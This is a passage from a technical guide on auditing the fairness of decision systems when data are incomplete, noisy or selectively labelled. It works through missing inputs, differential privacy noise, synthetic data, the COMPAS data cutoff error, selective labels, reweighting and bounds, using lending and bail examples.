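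A copy of the system did about as well as the original when both had the same number of test records, but the auditor also needs records to train the copy. To get 90% of estimates inside the baseline interval in Georgia, she would need about 20,000 records, roughly 160% more than the 7,750 in the baseline audit.

### Missing inputs

Missing inputs affect the measured gap only if the auditor has to generate the predictions herself. ProPublica's file included the COMPAS scores, so missing inputs can't have changed COMPAS's selection or error rates. Zaccour and colleagues nonetheless mention a suspicion that the file lacked some of COMPAS's inputs and that this may have altered the fairness measures.

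When the auditor does run the system on incomplete records, some people get a different prediction. Suppose a share f of approvals turn into refusals and a share g of refusals turn into approvals. If f and g are the same in both groups, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − f − g)

Larger gaps lose more points. With f and g both at 5%, a 60-point gap falls to 54 points, while a 5-point gap falls to 4.5.

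If the changes differ between groups, they can create a gap. A lender might approve both groups equally often because group B has lower incomes but longer job histories than group A. Without the income column, the system would approve group B more often, and the auditor would report a gap that the real system doesn't have.

The researchers removed inputs one at a time, starting with the least important. The results became unreliable after five to seven removals in Georgia and after two or three in New York. Large gaps shrank towards zero, sometimes far enough for an auditor to miss them.

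The study probably overstates how fragile large gaps are. Because the researchers assigned people to groups according to the system's original predictions, any change in those predictions weakened the link between group and prediction. In the large-gap version of the Georgia audit, removing the least important input left only 12% of selection-rate estimates inside the baseline interval, compared with 93% in the version with real group labels. A real gap usually arises through particular inputs, such as income, and removing an unrelated minor input would hardly change it.

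### Values missing in one group

Organizations often have less complete records for disadvantaged groups. To simulate this, Zaccour and colleagues deleted between 1% and 60% of the values of the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. The audit then showed a gap when the system treated the groups equally, and slightly understated the gap when it was large.

The same shares f and g can produce both results. Suppose blank values turn 10% of group B's approvals into refusals and 5% of its refusals into approvals, while group A's predictions stay the same:

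| | A's selection rate | B's true rate | B's measured rate | True gap | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 47.5% | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Large gap | 80% | 20% | 22% | 60 points | 58 points |

When the system approves few people in group B, blank values can reverse many refusals but few approvals, so the gap shrinks. But if blank values only ever led to refusals, they would widen the gap in both rows.

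With 1% of the values missing, 72% of estimates stayed inside the baseline interval when the auditor had access to the system, and 25% did when she used a copy of it. The researchers conclude that even 1% can undermine an audit, but their detailed results cast doubt on this. In Georgia, with real group labels, 94–95% of estimates stayed inside, about what one would expect with no fault in the data. In New York, the shares for the three measures were 61%, 60% and 59%, the same as after removing the least important input. Something common to both experiments, perhaps a smaller sample, may have caused most of the drop in New York.

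The 25% for copies is also a poor measure of the harm from missing values, because it hardly changes as more values go missing, falling only from 26% with 5% missing to 21% with 20% missing. In the large-gap cases, no estimates from copies stayed inside even with only 1% of values missing, although about 70% did in the sample-size experiment, which used the same number of test records. The missing 1% is unlikely to explain that difference.

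There is much stronger evidence that larger shares of missing values do harm. In Georgia, for audits with access to the system and real group labels, about 73% of estimates stayed within range when 5% of values were missing, but only about 4% did when 20% were missing.

### Privacy noise in the totals

An organization that won't release individual records may release totals with random noise added. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that any published result be at most e^ε times as likely with a given person's record in the data as without it, and vice versa. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

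Adding or removing one person changes one cell of the confusion matrices by one. The organization can therefore meet the standard by adding noise to every cell from a Laplace distribution, which has density

(ε/2) × exp(−ε|x|)

and standard deviation √2/ε. That is about 1.4 people per cell at ε = 1, about 2.8 at ε = 0.5 and about 28 at ε = 0.05.

The noise is equally large in a cell of 30 people and a cell of 30,000, so it does most harm to small groups. If n people in a group have the outcome and the true-positive rate is p, the noise adds an error to the measured rate of roughly

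(√2/ε) × √( p² + (1 − p)² ) / n

This error is inversely proportional to n, while the ordinary sampling error is inversely proportional to √n. For a true-positive rate of 80%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| People with the outcome | Sampling | Privacy noise, ε = 0.05 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.0 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

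The two errors are equal when n is about 8.5/ε², or 3,400 people at ε = 0.05 and only 34 at ε = 0.5.

The simulations fit this arithmetic. With the full audit data, all estimates stayed inside the baseline interval at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.05, between 63% and 99% did, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that a sample of 1,000 needs an ε of about 0.5 or more, while 0.05 is enough for a sample of more than 5,000. With samples of 1,000, many estimates fell outside the baseline interval even at ε = 1. In the large-gap cases, only 20% stayed inside in New York and 52% in Georgia. Without privacy noise, samples of that size would give 19% and 52%, so the noise did almost no additional harm here.

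These thresholds refer to the whole sample, but an auditor needs to apply them to the smallest group. If a group makes up 5% of 5,000 people and a fifth of its members have the outcome, its true-positive rate is calculated from only 50 people. Noise of 28 people per cell would make that rate meaningless.

An auditor who knows ε can add the squared privacy error to the sampling variance of each group's rate before computing the interval for the gap. She therefore has to ask the organization what ε it used and whether it replaced negative counts with zero, which would inflate small cells on average.

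Some organizations may offer a single noisy fairness score instead of a table. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) proposes three such scores, one of which approximates how strongly a protected characteristic and an outcome depend on each other. The scores are useful for comparing datasets that nobody is allowed to inspect. But they are never negative, so they don't show which group is worse off, and they describe the data rather than a system's errors.

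A system can also be trained with differential privacy, which protects people in the training data but not those in the audit data. When Zaccour and colleagues trained systems this way in Georgia, accuracy fell from 67% to between 62% and 64%. The baseline intervals were wider, so an audit of such a system needs more records. Missing inputs also shifted large gaps more than they did for ordinary systems.

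### Synthetic data

Synthetic records describe artificial people. The organization fits a statistical model to its real file and gives the auditor only records drawn from that model. Synthetic data gave the worst results in the simulations, although the consulting firm Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have presented it as a tool for audits.

Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators, producing 100 synthetic samples for each dataset. One generator, PrivBayes, combines a network of links between columns with differential privacy. Its samples consistently suggested parity, whether the true gap was small or large. Estimates from the other three partly reflected the difference between small and large gaps but still understated the gaps. When the true gap was large, no generator produced estimates inside the baseline interval.

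A synthetic data generator reproduces the relationships between columns only approximately, and a fairness gap is a relationship between the group label and the prediction. If a share s of the synthetic people have a group label unrelated to their other columns, the selection-rate gap shrinks to 1 − s times its true size, however many records are generated.

The artificial large gaps were a hard test, because a generator had to learn how group membership depended on the system's predictions. But the generators also did badly with real group labels. In New York, at most 15% of any generator's estimates fell inside the baseline interval on any measure. PrivBayes had one apparent success, in Georgia, where 84% of its estimates of the small gap in true-positive rates fell inside the interval. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that always estimates parity will look right whenever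 the true gap is close to zero.

An auditor can use synthetic records to test her code before the real data arrive, but she shouldn't report a gap computed from them. Noisy confusion matrices are a better choice if the organization refuses to release real records.

### Checks to run on receipt

The simulations applied one fault at a time. Zaccour and colleagues expect that several faults together would make a dataset unusable, but they didn't test this. Faults can also cancel each other out and leave a plausible result, so it is safer to run all the checks before computing any gap.

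1. **Count the records by group, prediction and outcome.** Compare the counts with figures from another source, such as the number of decisions in the organization's annual report. A shortfall in one cell matters more than the same shortfall spread evenly.
2. **Count the missing values in every column, by group and by prediction.** Suppose 5% of the approved people in group B have no recorded income, but 40% of the refused people don't. If the auditor drops the incomplete records, group B's selection rate rises from 50% to 61%. The overall share of missing values, 22.5%, wouldn't reveal this.
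3. **Ask for the full list of the system's inputs and compare it with the columns supplied.** Without the list, she can't know that an input is missing. If she has both stored predictions and access to the system, she can run the system on the supplied inputs and compare the results. Frequent disagreement means that inputs are missing or altered, or that the system has changed since.
4. **Ask how the organization chose the records and what it did to protect privacy.** The answer should cover removed columns, merged categories, hidden small counts, added noise with its ε, and any synthetic records.

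The fourth check matters because a biased selection can look like a complete file. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2025) examined the interfaces through which the two companies give researchers data under the EU's Digital Services Act. It found that filters made the data incomplete and gave a structurally biased picture of the platforms. The study wasn't a fairness audit, but a lender's export could have similar filters. An organization could also deliberately pick records that make its system look fair. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking for a list of record numbers and drawing the random sample herself.

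If the organization cites data protection law as a reason to send less data, the auditor can reply that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate" for their purpose as well as limited to what is necessary.

Several of these checks now have standard formulas. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, defines 18 metrics, including completeness, uniqueness, coverage and label quality. According to Markovic's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (2026), the working group behind the report also built an open-source tool that scores a dataset on all 18. An auditor can put the definitions in her data request, so she and the organization mean the same thing by "complete". The metrics for lineage and traceability also give her a reason to ask where each column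 came from and how the organization transformed it.

But high scores don't show that data are fit for a fairness audit. ETSI defines completeness for a column, a record or a whole dataset, not for a group. If the lender's file has 14 columns and 10,000 borrowers, and half of group B has no recorded income, the file is still 99.3% complete. ETSI's test on the Adult census data gave 99.1%, although 5.6% of people had no recorded occupation. The Adult file marks missing values with a question mark, so a program that counts only empty cells would have found none. An auditor should look for such codes first, then calculate each column's completeness separately by group and prediction.

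The other scores need similar care. Adult gets full marks for coverage because all five racial categories appear in it, but a category with one person would count as much as one with thousands. The "representation bias" score of 0.36 is the share of women with high incomes divided by the share of men. It measures a difference in recorded incomes, which may be real, rather than whether the file includes enough women. The label-quality score of 100% comes from checking the labels of only 153 of the 32,561 people in the file. All 153 had very large capital gains and a high-income label. ETSI acknowledges that measuring the accuracy of demographic data often requires an outside source, such as tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

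## Who was left out of the data

All of these checks cover only people who are in the data. An auditor also has to ask who is missing, because the rule for including people can bias the measured gap between groups no matter how large the sample is. Statisticians call this selection bias. The data behind ProPublica's audit of COMPAS contains a well-documented case.

### The cutoff in the COMPAS data

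ProPublica wanted to know who reoffended within two years of being scored. It had scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and criminal records up to April 1, 2016. The records cover less than two years for anyone scored after April 1, 2014, so those people should have been left out of the sample. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. Someone scored in October 2014 and rearrested that December was kept in the sample, while someone scored on the same day and not rearrested was dropped.

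The rule admitted 998 reoffenders whom the cutoff should have excluded. Including them raised the share of people who had reoffended from 36.2% (2,253 of 6,216) to 45.1% (3,251 of 7,214).

The error is easy to see after sorting the file by date. The recidivism rate was between 35% and 38% in every quarter for people scored before April 2014, but 99% or 100% in the later quarters. An auditor can run this check on any file with entry dates, and a jump in the rate near the end of the period is a reason to ask how the organization handled recent cases.

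Barenstein's counts by race show which measures the error changed. A medium or high score counts as a "positive", which is bad for the defendant. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low score, and the negative predictive value is the share of low scorers who did not reoffend.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected | Gap, original | Gap, corrected |
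| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recidivism rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% | −19.7 | −20.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 78.4% | −6.1 | −5.9 |

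The correction changed only the number of reoffenders, so the false-positive rates stayed the same. The false-negative rates hardly moved because the 998 extra reoffenders happened to have similar scores to the rest (62% medium or high, against 63%). Each predictive value is calculated from people with both outcomes, so the surplus of reoffenders had raised the positive predictive value and lowered the negative one.

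ProPublica's main finding therefore stands. Black defendants who did not reoffend were still nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. The correction matters more for Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, which defended the scores with predictive values and used ProPublica's faulty data without noticing the error. In the corrected data, 48% of all people labeled high risk did not reoffend, up from 39%. The racial gap in positive predictive value was just short of statistical significance in the original data, but it is 2.7 standard errors from zero in the corrected data. That makes it harder to claim that a high score means the same thing for both races, at least when scores are split into two groups like this.

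The correction is probably incomplete. ProPublica also required people who did not reoffend to have spent two years outside jail or prison, but it didn't require this of reoffenders. Barenstein ran a survival analysis, which counts each person only for as long as the records follow them and so doesn't need a cutoff. It put two-year recidivism at 34% in the full data, compared with 37% in the corrected file and 46% in ProPublica's. If the people with long sentences had unusually high scores, restoring them would also change the false-positive rates. (All of these figures count rearrests, which are only a stand-in for offending.)

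### Outcomes known only for some decisions

ProPublica's rule selected people by outcome, which distorted the predictive values but largely spared the error rates. When a decision determines whose outcome anyone learns, it distorts the error rates and largely spares the predictive values. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approved them, and a court learns whether defendants miss their hearings only if it released them. Computer scientists call these outcomes selective labels. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias, which arises because doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

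Suppose 2,000 people in group B apply to the lender from the running example, and 1,000 of them would repay. The system approves 800 of those and 200 of the others. When the loans fall due, the lender knows that 800 people repaid and 200 didn't, so it can compute a positive predictive value of 80%. It can't compute the true-positive rate, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody knows. If the auditor uses only people with known outcomes, she gets 800 / 800, or 100%. She would also get 100% if the system had approved only ten of the applicants who would repay, since everyone in her data has a loan.

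*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in true-positive rates among accepted applicants is always zero, whatever the gap among all applicants. In the paper's simulated lending market, three algorithms were designed to satisfy fairness or other constraints but measured the gap only among accepted applicants. They ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 for an algorithm optimized only for reward.

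The measured gap can even change direction if someone other than the audited system made the past decisions. Suppose loan officers decided the old applications, and the lender wants to audit a new system on those applications. In group B, the new system would approve 500 of the 1,000 people who would repay, a true-positive rate of 50%. But the officers lent to only 400 of those 1,000 people, and the system would approve 360 of the 400. Because repayment is known only for people who received loans, the measured rate is 90%. If the officers lent to everyone in group A and the system's rate there is 80%, the audit shows a 10-point advantage for group B when the true gap is a 30-point disadvantage.

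Comparing applicants with borrowers is only a rough check for who is missing from the data. In the Australian loan data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans. The gap looks small, but these percentages don't show how refused applicants differed from funded ones within each group.

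Sometimes people are selected into the data before the audited decision. Prosecutors make charging decisions only about people the police have arrested, and race may have affected the arrests. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) examines what such data can show about the charging decision alone. It assumes that the groups of cases being compared have the same distribution of potential outcomes, which roughly means that prosecutors would charge them equally often if they saw everyone as the same race. Even if this holds, the result covers only charging. Auditors should state whether the gap they report describes everyone who might have been arrested, everyone arrested, or everyone charged.

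### How the observed gap splits

An auditor can again predict the missing outcomes from the known ones, but under selective labels the known ones aren't a random sample. Valdrighi and colleagues derive how this distorts the gap. For each group, let r be the share of people refused, and let ε be the predicted repayment rate among them minus the true one. For the gap in base rates,

observed gap = true gap + (r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B)

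The part in brackets is the selection term. It vanishes if the predictions for refused people are right on average, or if the errors of the two groups cancel. For true-positive rates, the errors multiply each group's rate instead:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − rε / b)

where b is the group's base rate after the model has filled in the missing outcomes.

In the running example, the system refuses half of each group, and 20% of the refused people would have repaid. Suppose the model correctly predicts 20% for group A but predicts 30% for group B. Group B's base rate then appears to be 55% instead of 50%, and its true-positive rate appears to be 80% × 50/55, or about 73%, instead of 80%. The auditor would report a 7-point gap between the groups that doesn't exist.

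Auditors can still bound the true gap. For base rates, if the observed gap and the selection term are each at most half of a chosen tolerance, the true gap is within that tolerance. The conditions for true-positive rates are stricter. In the example, to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, predictions for refused people must be off by at most about 1.2 points on average in each group.

The auditor can't check this directly because she doesn't have outcomes for the people it concerns. Valdrighi and colleagues use data on accepted applicants to estimate a limit on the error, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants. This works only if decisions depended only on recorded facts and every kind of applicant who might be refused also had some chance of acceptance. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed score doesn't meet the second condition.

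### What censored data can still reveal

How people made the earlier decisions determines whether recorded facts explain who is missing. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a simple lending diagram, arrows run from an applicant's features, such as income and credit history, to the lender's decision and to repayment. Another arrow runs from the decision to the data, because only approved applicants appear there.

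Auditors can use the repayment rate of approved applicants for refused applicants with the same recorded features only if the decision is unrelated to repayment among applicants who share those features. In that case, both groups would repay equally often.

| How the earlier decisions were made | Repayment rate for given features and group | Mix of features among all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
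| By an algorithm that used only recorded facts | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person who also used unrecorded facts, which affect repayment only through recorded ones | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| By a person who also used unrecorded facts, which affect repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

Giving the person an algorithm's recommendation doesn't change the last two rows. The classic example of an unrecorded fact is whether a defendant's family has come to court, which a judge notices and which may also help predict whether the defendant reoffends.

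In this setting the refused applicants' whole rows are missing, so ordinary estimates of both selection rates and error rates are wrong at any sample size. The right-hand column is the easier one to repair, because a lender can keep its refused applicants' files even though it can't know whether they would have repaid. With those files and the recoverable repayment rates, the auditor can compute a true-positive rate for all applicants:

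true-positive rate = expected repayers whom the system approves / expected repayers among all applicants

The auditor estimates how many applicants would repay by multiplying the number of applicants with each set of features by their repayment rate. The number must include refused applicants, so she should ask for their files even if they contain no outcomes. She should also estimate repayment rates separately by group, in case group membership affects repayment directly, for example because borrowers in one group face discrimination at work.

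All of this depends on drawing the right diagram. Reversing one arrow can change the answer, for instance if the diagram shows test scores determining a person's skill when skill actually determines the scores.

Goel and colleagues also tried to show how large the distortion can be by deleting low-scoring people from the Adult and COMPAS training data and then applying several fairness algorithms. One algorithm produced gaps in false-positive rates of less than one percentage point in the censored records, but 7.3 points (Adult) and 6.1 points (COMPAS) in complete test data. Because the algorithm was fitted to the censored records, ordinary overfitting may explain part of the difference. They also cite Kallus and Zhou's study of a classifier trained on people stopped by New York police. The classifier was meant to give the groups equal opportunity, but in the city's general population it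 would wrongly target up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people and only 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people.

### Reweighting to the full population

If recorded facts explain who is missing, the auditor can weight people with known outcomes to also represent similar people whose outcomes are unknown. Each person's weight is one divided by their chance of having a known outcome, given those facts.

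Suppose 1,000 high earners and 1,000 low earners in group B applied for loans, and 70% of the high earners and 30% of the low earners would repay. Loan officers approved 80% of the high earners and 20% of the low earners, without regard to anything else that affects repayment. A new system would approve all the high earners and none of the low earners. It would therefore approve 700 of the 1,000 applicants who would repay, a true-positive rate of 70%. Among the people who received loans, 560 high earners and 60 low earners repaid, so the measured rate is 560 / 620, or about 90%. Giving the high earners a weight of 1.25 and the low earners a weight of 5 turns these counts into 700 and 300, which gives the correct rate of 70%. The weighted estimate is less precise, because 60 people now represent 300.

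Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this to a different population, such as applicants in another city. They multiply each weight by how common that kind of person is in the new population relative to the old one. The method requires data on the new population's features, but not its outcomes, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Among people with the same recorded features, having a known outcome is unrelated to the outcome itself.
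- People with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations.
- Every kind of person had some chance of having a known outcome.
- No kind of person in the new population is absent, or almost absent, from the old one.

Auditors can't test the first two directly from the data, and can test the third only in part. Ulichney and Coston also combine the weights with a model that predicts the system's error for each kind of person. In experiments on intensive-care records, their method estimated the true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

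In lending, the first assumption often fails. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't among the scoring model's inputs. Weights based on the recorded inputs can't correct for that. An auditor should ask how often staff overrule the system and whether they record the reason.

### Following up a random sample

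A lender can avoid all these assumptions by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues used loans that a lender had approved at random to test methods for correcting the bias. They found that a test set of ordinary accepted customers gave misleading results.

Such a sample doesn't have to be huge. If the lender in the running example approved a random 200 of the applicants it had refused in each group, the follow-up would contribute a standard error of about 3.2 points to the gap in true-positive rates. But about 320 of the 400 loans would go unpaid, so few lenders will volunteer. A hospital can more easily offer a diagnostic test to a random sample of the patients it would normally leave untested, but no court will release defendants at random for an audit.

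### Using decision-makers of differing leniency

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this to audit an algorithm they had built to recommend who should be released before trial. Their data covered 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges.

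If a judge released everyone, we could see how many defendants of each race commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again before trial. No judge does this, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the fitted line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. Using the same procedure, they estimated that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released and would be released by the algorithm. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants but only 49% of Black defendants.

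The gap in recommended release was 7.9 percentage points, averaged over people who would and wouldn't commit misconduct. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, which suggests that selective labels did little harm in this case. But New York judges released 73% of defendants, so only about a quarter of outcomes were missing. A lender that refuses most of its applicants is missing far more outcomes and has no reason to expect such a small bias.

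The method needs cases to be randomly assigned to judges, at least within the same court and time period, and it needs the trend among lenient judges to continue up to a 100% release rate. It also works for human decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the same researchers, attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in New York release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they used the method to design algorithms that didn't have the gap and predicted misconduct more accurately.

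An auditor who distrusts the extrapolation can use a range instead, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) proposes. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants, and 30% of all the judge's defendants are released and commit misconduct. The true misconduct rate then lies between 30% and 40%, depending on what the detained 10% would have done. Each judge's decisions give such a range, and if defendants are assigned to judges at random, the true rate must lie within all of them.

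### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Without random assignment or a follow-up sample, the auditor can still compute bounds, the smallest and largest gap compatible with the data. In group B of the running example, the lender approved 800 people who repaid and refused 1,000 whose outcomes are unknown. If none of the refused people would have repaid, the true-positive rate is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 44%. If group A's rate is equally uncertain, the gap could be as large as 56 points in either direction, a range too wide to be of much use to the auditor. The same method applies when group membership is unrecorded.

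Assumptions about refused applicants narrow the range. If between 10% and 30% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, each group's true-positive rate lies between 73% and 89%, and the gap between groups is at most 16 points in either direction. Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounds from a substitute outcome, such as whether a refused mortgage applicant defaulted on a credit card. These bounds hold only if the substitute matches the real outcome equally often for refused and approved applicants with the same features.

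The researchers applied another version of their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. Among funded applicants, a credit score's mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened) was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The researchers then allowed for unfunded applicants being riskier than funded ones with the same recorded features. The difference between the income groups could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. With this breakdown value, a lender and an auditor can debate whether a ratio that high is plausible for this bank. Even before this adjustment, the score ranked applicants by risk about equally well in both income groups, so a finding about one measure doesn't carry over to another.

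Some conclusions need no assumption about the refused applicants. American employment law forbids a selection practice with a disparate impact if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how to look for better alternatives when outcomes are missing. They measure fairness by the gap in selection rates, which doesn't depend on outcomes, and accuracy by the share of wrong decisions. In some cases the available data are enough to show that the current system falls short of the best possible trade-off between the two. They can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

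## Missing values in the inputs

Many people in the data have incomplete records, such as a blank where their income should be. How an auditor should treat a blank depends on whether the system had the value when it made its decision. If an applicant never stated an income, the system decided without one, so the auditor has to test the system with the income left blank. If the system had the income and only the auditor's copy lacks it, she has to find out or estimate what the system decided.

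### Blanks that the system also meets

A deployed system needs a rule for handling incomplete applications. If income is missing, it might fill in the average, treat the blank as zero, or pass the case to a member of staff. This rule is part of the system, and it can hurt a group that leaves more blanks.

Suppose the lender's system refuses everyone who doesn't state an income and approves half of the other applicants. If 5% of group A and 20% of group B leave income blank, the selection rates are 47.5% and 40%. An auditor who drops the incomplete records finds a rate of 50% in both groups and misses the gap of 7.5 points. Filling in the blanks with plausible incomes would also hide the gap.

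Some fairness toolkits drop incomplete data automatically, so an auditor can make this mistake without intending to. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) reported that AI Fairness 360 and Fairness-Comparison dropped incomplete rows, Themis-ML dropped incomplete columns, and Aequitas expected a file without blanks. The packages may have changed since, so it is worth checking that the number of people in the results matches the number in the file.

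Some values are blank because there was nothing to record. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a health survey in which people who haven't been ill skip the question about how quickly they got care. A blank can also be informative, since people who don't answer questions about their drinking are more likely to have a drinking problem. Some models therefore have an extra yes/no input for each column that marks whether the value is missing. An auditor who fills in a blank also switches off its marker, which may change the prediction.

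### What dropping incomplete records does

If values are missing only from the audit copy of the data, the best remedy is to ask for the stored predictions. The audit can then include every borrower who has a prediction, an outcome label and a group label, even if their income is missing. Dropping these borrowers loses good data and can distort the result.

Suppose 1,000 people in group B repaid their loans, and the system approves 800 of them. Records are incomplete for 10% of the approved people and 40% of the refused people, perhaps because people with unstable jobs often leave the income box blank and the system tends to refuse them. Dropping the incomplete records leaves 720 approved and 120 refused, so the measured true-positive rate is 720 / 840, or 85.7%, instead of 80%. If group A's records are complete and its rate is also 80%, the auditor reports a 5.7-point gap that doesn't exist.

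The size of the distortion follows from the odds, meaning p / (1 − p) for a rate p. If c₁ is the share of approved people with complete records and c₀ the share of refused people, then

measured odds = true odds × c₁ / c₀

In this example, the odds of approval among complete records are 4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 6, which corresponds to a rate of 6/7. The distortion depends only on the ratio of c₁ to c₀. If 90% of records were incomplete among both approved and refused people, the auditor would have a much smaller sample but no systematic error. The distortion can also reverse a gap. If group B's true rate were 75%, the same pattern of missing values would make it appear to be 81.8%, above group A's 80%.

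When both groups have the same pattern of missing values, equal rates stay equal, but a true gap changes size. For example, rates of 80% and 60% would become 85.7% and 69.2%, shrinking the gap from 20 percentage points to 16.5.

Some measures escape. If the people in group B who didn't repay have the same pattern of blanks, the results for the group are:

| Measure | True | After dropping incomplete records |
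| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 50% | 60% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 85.7% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 27.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

The positive predictive value remains accurate because it depends only on approved people, who all had the same chance of having a complete record.

Vazquez, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data*, state the general condition for regression. An analysis of complete records converges on the right answer if, for given values of the explanatory variables, completeness doesn't depend on the variable that the regression explains. In an audit of selection or error rates, that variable is the prediction. Dropping records is therefore harmless

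- for selection rates, if approved and refused people within each group are equally likely to have complete records;
- for true-positive rates, if the same holds among the people in each group who have the outcome;
- for false-positive rates, if it holds among those who don't.

If this condition holds, losing half of group B's records and none of group A's does no harm. The usual labels for missingness don't determine whether complete-case analysis is valid. Vazquez and colleagues point out that it works in some cases where data are missing not at random and fails in some where data are missing at random. The example above is one of those missing-at-random failures if the blanks depend only on the prediction and the prediction is recorded.

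Audits that pool data from several branches or hospitals need extra care. Vazquez and colleagues prove that the condition only has to hold within each site, but their proof assumes that the same relationship applies at every site. Suppose one branch approves 90% of its 1,000 repayers and another approves 70% of its 1,000. If the second branch has lost half its records at random, the loss distorts neither branch's own rate, but it raises the pooled rate from 80% to 83.3%.

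### Filling in and weighting

An auditor who has no stored predictions but can run the system may not need to estimate much. She can run each incomplete record twice, with the lowest and the highest plausible income. If the decision is the same both times, the missing income doesn't matter. (This assumes that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Otherwise she has to try values in between.)

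In the example, 160 repayers have incomplete records. If the auditor knew nothing about them, group B's true-positive rate could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. If the two runs agree for 120 of them, approving 60 and refusing 60, the range narrows to between 78% and 82%.

For the remaining records, the simplest method is to fill in a single typical value, but this is risky when the system has a cutoff. Suppose the system approves everyone with an income above $30,000. A fifth of group B have no recorded income, and the system actually approved half of them. If the auditor fills in the overall average of $35,000, all of them pass, and group B's selection rate rises from 50% to 60%. If she fills in the group's own average of $28,000, they all fail, and the rate falls to 40%.

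Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing several plausible values for each blank from a model based on the recorded facts. The auditor makes perhaps 20 completed copies of the file, runs the system on each, and averages the 20 gaps. The model has to include the group label, or the filled-in incomes will be too similar across groups. When she is measuring error rates, it also has to include the outcome label. Suppose a fifth of the incomes in group B are missing at random, and the model ignores repayment and every other fact related to it. The system would then approve about 50% of the filled-in records whether or not the person repaid. The true-positive rate would fall from 80% to 74%, and the false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 26%. An auditor can use repayment to fill in incomes, although a developer can't do so for an applicant because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will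 repay.

The auditor's interval should reflect the uncertainty about the blanks. With m copies, Rubin's standard formula is

total variance = average squared standard error + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the gap across copies

If each of 20 copies gives a standard error of 1.3 points and the gaps vary across copies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error is about 1.7 points. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel left multiple imputation out of the experiments in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) because they knew of no suitable way to pool fairness measures. That seems too pessimistic for the audit of a fixed system, because the formula covers differences between two averages, such as a gap in selection rates. Ratios and the largest gap among many groups are harder to pool.

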